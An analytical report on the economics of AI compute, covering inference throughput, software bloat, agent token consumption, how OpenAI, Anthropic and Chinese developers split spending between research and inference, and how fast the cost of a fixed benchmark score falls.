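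Speculative decoding reduces how often the rack has to fetch the large model's parameters. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each correct guess saves one fetch. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. It helps only while data movement is the limit, because checking guesses takes extra arithmetic.

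On paper, the rack could produce about 640,000 output tokens per second. Epoch AI fitted three values in its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass. The 30% figure also reflects the time chips spend sending data to each other. These losses lower the estimate to about 400,000 tokens per second.

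That is 63% of the theoretical figure, close to the 65% for arithmetic, probably because an operator with enough users can enlarge the batch until arithmetic becomes the limit, which avoids most of the loss from poor bandwidth. Operators with fewer users lose much more. Before the adjustment, the model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, though it was closer for the runs with the highest output. None of the Kimi runs used a full rack of 72 chips, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation.

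### Wirth's law

Much of this loss comes from physical limits and uneven demand, whereas Wirth's law, that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, is about the software itself. In *A Plea for Lean Software*, Wirth credited the law to Martin Reiser and quoted it with some humour. He thought such laws could be neither proved nor refuted, but he gave figures. Early text editors had managed with 8,000 bytes of storage, and their successors needed 100 times as much to do roughly the same job. From 1978 to 1993, Intel's processors became 335 times as powerful and about three times as expensive. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37% a year before adjusting for inflation, which is not far from the recent pace of AI chips.

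Taken literally, the law predicts that software gets slower for users even when a dollar buys 49% more speed each year. For that to happen, the fraction of the speed that reaches users must shrink by about a third every year (1 − 1/1.49). A fraction that started at 50% would fall to 15% in three years.

Machine-learning software has the bulk that Wirth described. In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022), Zhang, Alhanahnah and colleagues found that PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most popular frameworks for building models, were growing by about 400,000 and 500,000 lines of code a year. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Zhang and Ali-Eldin ran ten jobs across four frameworks and recorded which code each job used. Depending on the job, 46% to 72% of the CPU code and 66% to 75% of the GPU code was unnecessary. Most of the unused GPU code existed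 only to support other GPU models.

Unused code adds little time, however, because the chip never runs it. When Zhang and Ali-Eldin removed it, jobs finished 2.6 seconds sooner on average, mainly because the software loaded faster, and the time saved hardly depended on the length of the job. An eight-second job became 45% shorter, while the longest job, an 80-minute training run, became 0.0% shorter. Bloat of this kind is irrelevant to a training run of several weeks, but it matters more to operators who start and stop models all day, as Ant Group would have to do to lend out its idle chips.

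AI software has been getting faster. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports that utilisation when training a GPT-3-sized model on H100s with 16-bit numbers rose from 34% to 54% during 2024, on unchanged hardware. For inference, NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that the same GB300 system produced 2.77 times as much output per GPU as six months earlier when running DeepSeek-R1 in a standard industry benchmark. According to Nvidia, speculative decoding raised the output of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per second per GPU, at the same speed for each user.

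Nvidia has an interest in showing that its chips improve after purchase, but large gains also reveal how poor the software was at the start. In the company's tests with DeepSeek-V3, the training framework JAX became nearly ten times as fast on the GB300 in six months, reaching 1,025 trillion operations per second per chip. It must therefore have started at little more than 100 trillion, about 2% of the chip's rated 8-bit speed of roughly 5,000 trillion. Buyers who used JAX in the first months got only a small fraction of the speed they had paid for. The loss shrank as the software improved, contrary to Wirth's law, which says that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up.

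### Tokens that help and tokens that don't

The law may fit better if we count tokens per task instead of operations per second. A chip can run at full speed and still produce text that doesn't improve the answer.

Agents consume tokens mainly by re-reading, because they resend the whole conversation at each step. If each of k steps adds n tokens, the total number of tokens it reads is

n + 2n + … + kn = nk(k + 1)/2

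If each step adds 2,000 tokens and rereads all the earlier ones, a ten-step task reads 110,000 tokens in total and a fifty-step task reads 2.55 million, about 23 times as many for five times the steps. Keeping the cache avoids most of the arithmetic but not the memory traffic.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models from 2025 work on 500 real software problems, four times each. A problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Because a chat doesn't repair the software, these ratios don't measure waste. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most closely, re-reading cached tokens was the largest expense in every phase of the work, even though each cached token is very cheap.

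*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a different split between input and output costs. In its coding tasks, 96.3% of the input came from the cache, and output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. An output token therefore cost about 38 times as much as the average input token. The split depends on the tasks and on how long the agent works, but in both studies input accounts for about half of the cost or more.

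Agents need some of the tool output they read. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens that tools had returned to an agent. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

Harder problems take more tokens, so the best way to find out which tokens help is to compare several runs on the same problem. Bai and colleagues sorted each agent's four runs on a problem by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Bai and colleagues relate this to several studies from 2025 in which reasoning models did not become more accurate by thinking longer, and sometimes got stuck on irrelevant details.

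The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If the runs' costs are spread evenly over that range, the average run costs 1.5 times as much as the cheapest, so an agent that always worked at the lowest cost would save a third. That is about as much as one year of hardware progress saves, but accuracy would fall slightly.

Models also waste tokens on tasks they fail. All eight models failed 100 of the problems and solved 230 others. They generally spent more tokens on the ones they failed, probably because they couldn't tell when to give up. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. The software around the model also affects cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs that used the same model.

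More capable models don't have to use more tokens. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on an index of coding agents with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. This is a company's comparison with one unnamed rival, but Bai and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low token use. Much of token use therefore seems to depend on training, and developers can reduce it.

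### Whether the losses are growing

The effect of all this on growth comes down to one multiplication:

growth of useful compute per dollar = growth of rated speed per dollar × growth of the delivered fraction

Each term is a yearly factor, such as 1.49. If the delivered fraction stays constant, its factor is 1, and useful compute grows by the full 49% a year whether chips deliver 20% of their rated speed or 60%. At that pace, a buyer who loses half of the rated speed stays 1.7 years behind one who loses none. If the fraction fell from 40% to 30% over three years, useful compute would grow by 35% a year.

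There is some evidence that utilisation in training has fallen. SemiAnalysis measured 39.5% for 8-bit training of GPT-3 on H100s at the end of 2024. Nvidia's record for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 is 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 33% of the rated speed if the run used mainly 8-bit numbers. The two runs are not directly comparable, because GPT-3, unlike DeepSeek-V3, is not a mixture of experts and needs less communication between chips. Even if the whole drop were real, it would cancel only about five months of hardware progress at 49% a year.

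Shorter number formats can also lower utilisation without slowing the chips. During a month of training on 6,144 GB200s, engineers sometimes switched from a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers alone. Pedersen and colleagues found that each chip did about as much work per second either way. Utilisation was lower with the mix only because the rated speed was higher, so the extra rated speed had no value to a buyer in that run.

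A change in what companies use chips for could have a larger effect. Suppose half of a company's compute moves from pre-training at 35% utilisation to reinforcement learning at 20%. Its average falls to 27.5%, which cancels about seven months of hardware progress. Growth returns to its old rate once the shift is over. Improvements in utilisation also raise growth only temporarily. Software that raised utilisation from 34% to 54% in a year can't keep repeating that gain, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

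The measurements are scattered, but they fit a pattern in which the share of rated speed lost is large when a new chip arrives and shrinks as engineers adapt their software. A forecaster can reasonably treat this share as constant over several chip generations, but not from one year to the next.

An agent that takes ten steps reads each token it adds an average of 5.5 times, and one that takes fifty steps reads each an average of 25.5 times, even if it makes no mistakes. As developers give agents longer tasks, the amount agents read grows faster than the work they do, unless developers find ways to shorten the context without removing what the agents need.

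## How computing is divided between research, training and customers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research. If it divided its research compute as it had in 2024, about a tenth of that went to final training runs, so the runs that produced its released models took less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Most of the computation that better chips make affordable goes to experiments, customers, and companies that don't build frontier models.

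### Five developers and everyone else

OpenAI's computing is the easiest to estimate of any developer's because the company published the power capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to estimate the number of chips from this capacity. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for years. The capacity it adds each year should therefore contain about the same mix of chips as Nvidia sold that year, after some delay. This method gives about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

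OpenAI's spending leads to a similar result. The company reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025. If its fleet grew at a steady rate from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. OpenAI would then have paid about $2.03 per H100-equivalent per hour, close to the usual market price of about $2.

The evidence on Anthropic is less direct. An internal OpenAI memo estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. A single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, which also rents chips elsewhere, so Epoch AI estimates that the company had a million or more. It estimates that Elon Musk's xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, mostly in Memphis. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than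 4 million, or around 20% to 30% of the 12 to 16 million operating worldwide.

The shares used by Google's and Meta's frontier labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are harder to estimate. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but the labs share it with the rest of each company. Epoch AI's first guess is that each lab gets roughly half of its company's compute, which adds about 15% of the world total and brings the five developers to between 35% and 45%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting those chips could add another five percentage points.

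Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute, though the upper end of its estimates is close to half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that DeepMind alone used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread equal to about 9% of the world total of 16 million.

Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and recommender systems. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and serves Google's Gemini models to businesses. Meta uses large neural networks to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Outside estimates gave such systems about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, though their share has probably fallen since Meta began spending heavily on frontier AI later that year. Some of the remainder goes to smaller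 language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and companies that work on images, video, biology or robotics. Epoch AI doesn't estimate each group's share.

When chips get cheaper, a good part of the gain goes to better-targeted advertising and other uses that don't make the best models more capable.

### OpenAI's bill for 2024

The first detailed split for a leading developer comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The reports put OpenAI's spending for the year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was "amortized", meaning OpenAI spread the cost over several years and counted only one year's portion. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI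 draws the line between training and research. This gave a total of $5 billion for research compute, including training. With a three-year period, the total would be $6 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of final training runs for models released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The window starts late because companies finish training a model some time before they release it. The largest item is GPT-4.5. Satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, together with an outside estimate, suggest that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour:

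cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with all three values at the bottom of their ranges and $1.2 billion with all three at the top. For the other models, Epoch AI started from a range of FLOP, such as 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, and converted it to dollars. The final runs cost about $480 million in total, or 9.6% of research compute.

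Several of these inputs are uncertain. The investor documents included projections for the last three months of the year. The $1.8 billion for inference presumably excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, and so understates the total cost of serving them. But even if GPT-4.5 had cost twice the central estimate, final training runs would have made up only about 17% of research compute.

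### Two Chinese developers

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their research compute spending. Denain and Wu used these figures to check whether OpenAI was unusual. MiniMax spent $141 million in the four quarters to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the four quarters to June 2025. They compared each amount with the estimated cost of the final training runs for models the company released over a year starting one quarter later. Those runs cost about $32 million at MiniMax, or 22.6% of its research compute spending, and about $27 million at Z.ai, or 12.3%.

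To get error bars, Denain and Wu repeated the conversion from FLOP to dollars 50,000 times, each time drawing random values for utilisation, rental price and any training compute the company had not disclosed. Within a draw, every model got the same utilisation and price, since they regard these as market conditions. An error in either one therefore shifts the estimates for all the models in the same direction and doesn't average out.

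The largest uncertainty at MiniMax is the cost of the final run for its video model Hailuo 02, which was between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the total still includes MiniMax's research for Hailuo.

The totals also have problems. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending gives MiniMax $142 million for only the first three quarters of 2025. If that is correct, the company spent more than $141 million over four quarters, and the share of final runs was below 22.6%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its figure covers compute bought from outside suppliers but not research on its own machines. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give the assumed utilisation as 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another,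 and the lower range would make that part of training several times more expensive.

The shares also measure spending rather than useful operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug and restart failed jobs. If final runs receive 10% of the money and reach 30% utilisation, while everything else reaches 20%, final runs account for 14% of the useful operations.

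Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, since they can learn from published papers, rumours and the output of better models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, as does Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which a company can use as training data. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and estimates for three companies with such wide error bars are too little evidence to show whether the idea is right.

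The three cases do show how much room a developer has to shift compute between uses. A company that puts 10% of its research compute into final runs can double the compute for those runs by moving one ninth of the rest, without buying more chips. The size of its released models can therefore grow or stall for a year or two largely independently of how much compute its budget buys.

### Research against customers

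*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) has the best figures on OpenAI for 2025. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33% after inference costs, which implies that it spent about $8.8 billion on running its models. Roughly half of that went to serving people who use ChatGPT for free.

Inference's share of OpenAI's compute spending depends on which total is used. Sevilla and colleagues put inference at about 40% of OpenAI's compute and research and development at $15 billion. But the $8.8 billion for inference is 55% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid for cloud compute. The two shares can be reconciled if the $15 billion includes costs other than compute, such as researchers' pay. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 fit the $16 billion total reasonably well. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI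 had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, though some of the money was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

Neither estimate includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute. If so, serving customers took between half and two thirds of all the compute devoted to OpenAI's models.

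EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports first-half figures from Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. Compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion and revenue was $16.3 billion, up from $2.3 billion and $1.2 billion a year earlier. The expense covers both research and serving customers. Downing estimates that less than a third of it went to serving customers, which would leave about $6 billion or more for research in six months.

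The 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, allows a rough check. If it is the share of Anthropic's first-half revenue left after the cost of serving customers, that cost was about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill.

Before Anthropic's prospectus, outsiders had to rely on press reports, from which Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. The prospectus puts compute spending at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of that year. For the last quarter, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives revenue per dollar of compute as both 0.67 and 0.69. If revenue for the whole year was $4.5 billion, as the company had projected, about $2 billion of it came in the last quarter, when compute cost $2.8 billion to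 $2.9 billion. That would bring the year's compute spending to a little over $7 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The split between research and inference remains unconfirmed.

| | Research compute | Inference | Inference as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7 billion to $15 billion | $8.8 billion | 37% to 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
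| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6 billion or more | less than $3 billion | less than 33% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

At Anthropic, the share of compute used for customers seems to have fallen while revenue grew 14-fold. Both can happen if the company earns more on each unit of compute it uses for customers, because it can then bring in much more revenue and still have most of its chips free for research. Anthropic publishes a ratio of revenue to compute, which was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, points out that this ratio includes spending on research, so it doesn't give the profit margin on serving customers.

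Less is known about how research compute is used. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, half as much as research done by AI systems, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic expects such numbers to change if developers agree to slow down. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had been doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI values this use at the prices customers pay, which overstates what it costs OpenAI. But if the use keeps growing at close to that rate, running finished models will soon take up a good part of research compute.

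### How fast the bills are growing

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, You finds. Annualised spending grew about 4.2-fold a year from the middle of 2023 to the middle of that quarter. Growth has not slowed, as spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion, 4.3 times that of the same months of 2025, and third-quarter spending was 4.8 times that of a year earlier.

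OpenAI's spending is larger but has grown more slowly. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025.

Part of Anthropic's latest increase in compute spending went on higher prices. According to the amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill, "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the premium. If short-term compute cost twice as much, the $9.9 billion bought only what $7.4 billion would have bought at long-term prices, and the growth over a year earlier was 3.6-fold instead of 4.8-fold. In that case, some of the gain in chip price-performance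 went to suppliers that had chips available at short notice.

Anthropic is trying to avoid these prices by signing long contracts. By the time of the amendment, it had committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as dedicated data centres open. Tully puts the cloud and equipment contracts in the original filing at $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel.

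Such contracts also affect the split. A company that has to pay for a chip whether or not it uses it can give researchers the hours customers don't need at almost no extra cost. Anthropic has built software that decides which work runs on which supplier's chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so it can probably move at least some capacity between customers and researchers as demand changes. If customers buy less than Anthropic expects, research may well get more compute.

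Researchers also have more use for compute than they used to. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research and development had sped up over the past year and that AI itself had caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this overlooks the compute on which researchers test their ideas. He uses a model in which

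software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, because twice as many ideas compete for the same chips. Doubling both doubles progress. A company whose researchers have become more productive with AI therefore has a strong reason to buy more compute for them, and when Tadepalli counts that compute separately, AI's part of the acceleration drops below half. The exponents are assumptions, although he argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. The same reasoning helps to explain why research at Anthropic kept pace with such fast growth in sales.

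### Why neither side need crowd out the other

A simple model shows why a developer that wants to save money would not devote nearly all its computing to one use. It would avoid serving so many customers that nothing is left for training, and it would avoid training runs so large that the cost of serving customers becomes trivial by comparison.

There are two ways to improve a model's answers. The developer can spend more on training, which it pays for once, or it can use more computation for each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer. Let T be the cost of training, I the cost of inference per request and n the number of requests over the model's life. Suppose that

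quality = a·ln(T) + b·ln(I)

total cost = T + nI

Because of the logarithms, every doubling of T adds a fixed amount of quality, as does every doubling of I. The constants a and b set those amounts.

Raising T by 1% costs 0.01T and adds about 0.01a to quality, so a dollar spent on training adds a/T. Raising I by 1% costs 0.01nI, since the developer pays for it on every request, and adds about 0.01b. A dollar spent on inference therefore adds b/(nI). If the first number is larger, the developer can take a dollar from inference, put less than a dollar into training and get the same quality for less money. It can keep saving in this way until the two are equal:

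a/T = b/(nI), and therefore T/(nI) = a/b

The cheapest way to reach a given quality therefore splits spending in the fixed ratio a to b. If the two constants are equal, training and inference each get half, regardless of the model's quality or how many requests it answers.

Now let hardware improve. Quality depends on operations, and dollars matter only because they buy operations. If an operation costs p, the developer gets T/p operations for training and I/p for each answer, so

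quality = a·ln(T/p) + b·ln(I/p) = a·ln(T) + b·ln(I) − (a + b)·ln(p)

The last term doesn't depend on how the developer divides its money. A fall in p raises quality for any given budget, but it doesn't change the condition above, so the best ratio of spending is still a/b.

The result also holds when the two prices fall by different amounts. With separate prices for training and inference, the last term becomes −a·ln(p_T) − b·ln(p_I), which doesn't depend on the split of spending. If the price of inference falls faster than the price of training, as the recent improvement in capacity for agents suggests it might, the developer uses more operations for inference relative to training, but the share of its money spent on each stays the same.

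A model with a equal to b might cost $100 million to train and another $100 million to answer a billion requests, at 10 cents each. If a dollar buys 49% more operations, the developer can get the same quality for $67 million of training and $67 million of inference, or keep spending $100 million on each and use 49% more operations for both.

More requests change the best design for the model but not the ratio of training to inference spending. Suppose the model must answer four billion requests. With the old design, inference would cost $400 million and the total would be $500 million. Under the formula, it is best to spend $200 million on training and 5 cents per request. Quality stays the same, because doubling T makes up for halving I, and the total falls to $400 million, still split equally between training and inference.

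### Small models that train for longer

Developers make each answer cheaper by training a smaller model on more text. A model half the size costs about half as much to run, but it needs more training text to reach the same quality.

The scaling law that Ho and colleagues use can estimate how much more training compute a smaller model needs to reach the same error. If, for illustration, both of the law's exponents are one third, the model that needs the least training compute for a given error is the one whose parameter term, A/N^α, equals its text term, B/D^β. Halving that model's parameters makes the parameter term 26% larger. To keep the error the same, the text term must shrink by the same amount, which takes about 2.47 times as much text. Training compute is proportional to parameters times text, so it rises by only 23% (0.5 × 2.47 ≈ 1.23).

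| Model size | Training text | Training compute | Compute per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 14 | 3.6 | 1/4 |
| 1/8 | no amount is enough | – | 1/8 |

If operations cost the same in training and inference, halving a model's size saves money overall once the developer expects serving the original to cost about 47% as much as training it. Reducing the size further, from half to a quarter of the original, saves money only if serving the original would cost more than nine times as much as training it. OpenAI spent almost four times as much on inference in 2024 as on final training runs. Under these assumptions, a company with that spending ratio should train models well below the size that is cheapest to train, but not as small as a quarter of it.

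This advice changes as the number of customers grows. Better hardware alone doesn't change it, because hardware gains lower the cost of both the extra training and the inference it saves. Part of the spending on training is therefore an investment in cheaper inference.

### Where the formula stops holding

The last row of the table shows one limit of the logarithmic formula. In that formula, enough training can make up for any cut in inference. But under the scaling law, a model with an eighth of the parameters would still have too large an error even after training on an infinite amount of text. A badly trained model also won't solve a hard problem just because it gets more computing at inference. The formula can describe modest changes to an existing design, but not extreme ones.

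The constants a and b can also change. OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, took an estimated 1% to 30% as much training compute as the models they were built on. This relatively small amount of training gave users a new way to get better answers from more inference, which raises b relative to a and shifts the best split towards inference. Tasks where extra reasoning helps little, such as recalling a fact, have a lower b than difficult proofs, so a company's best split depends on what its customers ask for.

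A developer pays for training before it knows how many requests the model will serve. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about four months in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models earned $2 billion after inference costs in that period, and that the company had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. A developer that overestimates how long its model will stay competitive will train it too much for the number of requests it serves.

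Finally, T is the cost of one model, but most research compute goes to experiments. Their results carry over to later models, and failed experiments lead to no model. No simple rule assigns the cost of experiments to a particular set of requests.

### The formula against the reported spending

OpenAI's ratio of training to inference compute in 2024 was about 0.27 if T covers only final training runs, and 2.8 if it covers all research compute. No one has measured a and b for OpenAI's models, so we can't tell which ratio fits the formula better. According to the formula, however, cheaper chips alone should not change the ratio.

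Average performance per dollar nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's ratio of research to inference fell from 2.8 to somewhere between 0.8 and 1.7. Anthropic's ratio later rose, from about 1.5 in 2025 to more than 2 in the first half of 2026. Both companies had access to better chips, so hardware prices can't easily explain why their ratios moved in opposite directions. Differences in funding, number of free users and revenue per unit of compute are more likely causes. The formula is compatible with these changes, but this is a weak test because it could fit almost any pattern if a and b are free to change.

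The formula explains the differences between companies less well. It predicts that the number of requests has no effect on the ratio, yet Z.ai, which had few paying customers in early 2025, spent 20 times as much on research as on inference. MiniMax spent almost four times as much. Young companies fund research with investors' money, hoping for requests that may come years later, so their current spending on inference is a poor guide to the number of requests they are planning for.

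At the two companies with the largest AI businesses, inference has taken between about a quarter and just over half of the compute bill in every period with estimates, while each company's bill has roughly tripled or quadrupled every year. These few years of data support the assumption that inference and other uses of compute will both grow about as fast as total spending. But the split could change by a factor of two within a year, which is more than the yearly gain from better chips.

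## Why the same capability gets cheaper

In recent studies, the price of reaching a given score on an AI test falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, while better chips cut the price of computation by only about a third. Most of the difference comes from models that need less computation for the same answer, and some comes from sellers accepting lower margins. The best models have become more expensive to use because they do far more computation for each answer.

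### The price of a fixed score

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on it for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) report this 725-fold drop in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

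That was an unusually fast case. Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. On average, the cost fell 47% per quarter over about three years, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

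Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, find a fall of five- to tenfold a year. They collected prices from archived pages of the comparison site Artificial Analysis for April 2024 to November 2025, always taking the cheapest provider. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark in Epoch AI's tests. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a low price per token and still give expensive answers. To compare models with different scores, they fitted the equation

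ln(cost of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × years

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. At a constant score, cost falls by a factor of e^(−b₂) each year. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost.

| Yearly fall in cost (factor) | Best-value models (90% interval) | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
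|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | – | 1.6 |

The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in cost. How fast the cost falls also depends heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost falls fastest for new levels of performance, so part of the gap between the estimates of five and thirteen may come from how many recently reached scores each study includes. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on prices per token, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

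### Leaked questions and list prices

Benchmark questions can leak into later models' training data. A small, cheap model trained on the answers may then score as well as a more capable one, which makes the price of capability seem to fall faster than it does.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how much leaked benchmark questions could affect estimates of falling prices. Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale and compared it with 21,024 list prices. Ten of the benchmarks link older models to newer ones on this scale. Zhu could test nine of them for leaks, and on six, older and newer models performed differently in a way consistent with leaked questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated price fall from 53% to 30% a year under one statistical treatment and from 59% to 32% under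 another. Gundlach and colleagues use scores as reported, so leaks could inflate their estimates too.

Zhu's main estimate, which keeps all ten benchmarks, is that prices fell 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. This is a factor of 1.7 a year, far below the factors of five and thirteen in the other studies. One reason is that Zhu's estimate averages over all the models on sale with benchmark scores, whereas the other studies follow the cheapest. Zhu also calculated the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability. It fell 1.6-fold a year for the median level of January 2025 and 2.3-fold for the level that the top quarter of models had reached by then. Many models had already reached these levels when the period began, so the other two studies would lead us to expect slower falls.

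Average list prices may also miss what customers gain by switching models. For 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, a version of Zhu's index fell about sevenfold a year. When Zhu weighted each model by its share of the tokens used, the index fell about 21-fold a year. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on how the models are weighted.

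Zhu finds no clear fall in the price per completed task. However, Zhu's test relies on token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 and includes only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so it's too weak to refute the 13-fold estimate.

Prices fall mostly when new models appear. List prices for the same model fell by only 7% a year, while half of the decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index showed no clear change from January to July 2026. GPU rents rose early that year, which may have discouraged sellers from cutting prices. By October, public indexes of token prices had fallen sharply, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips 2026).

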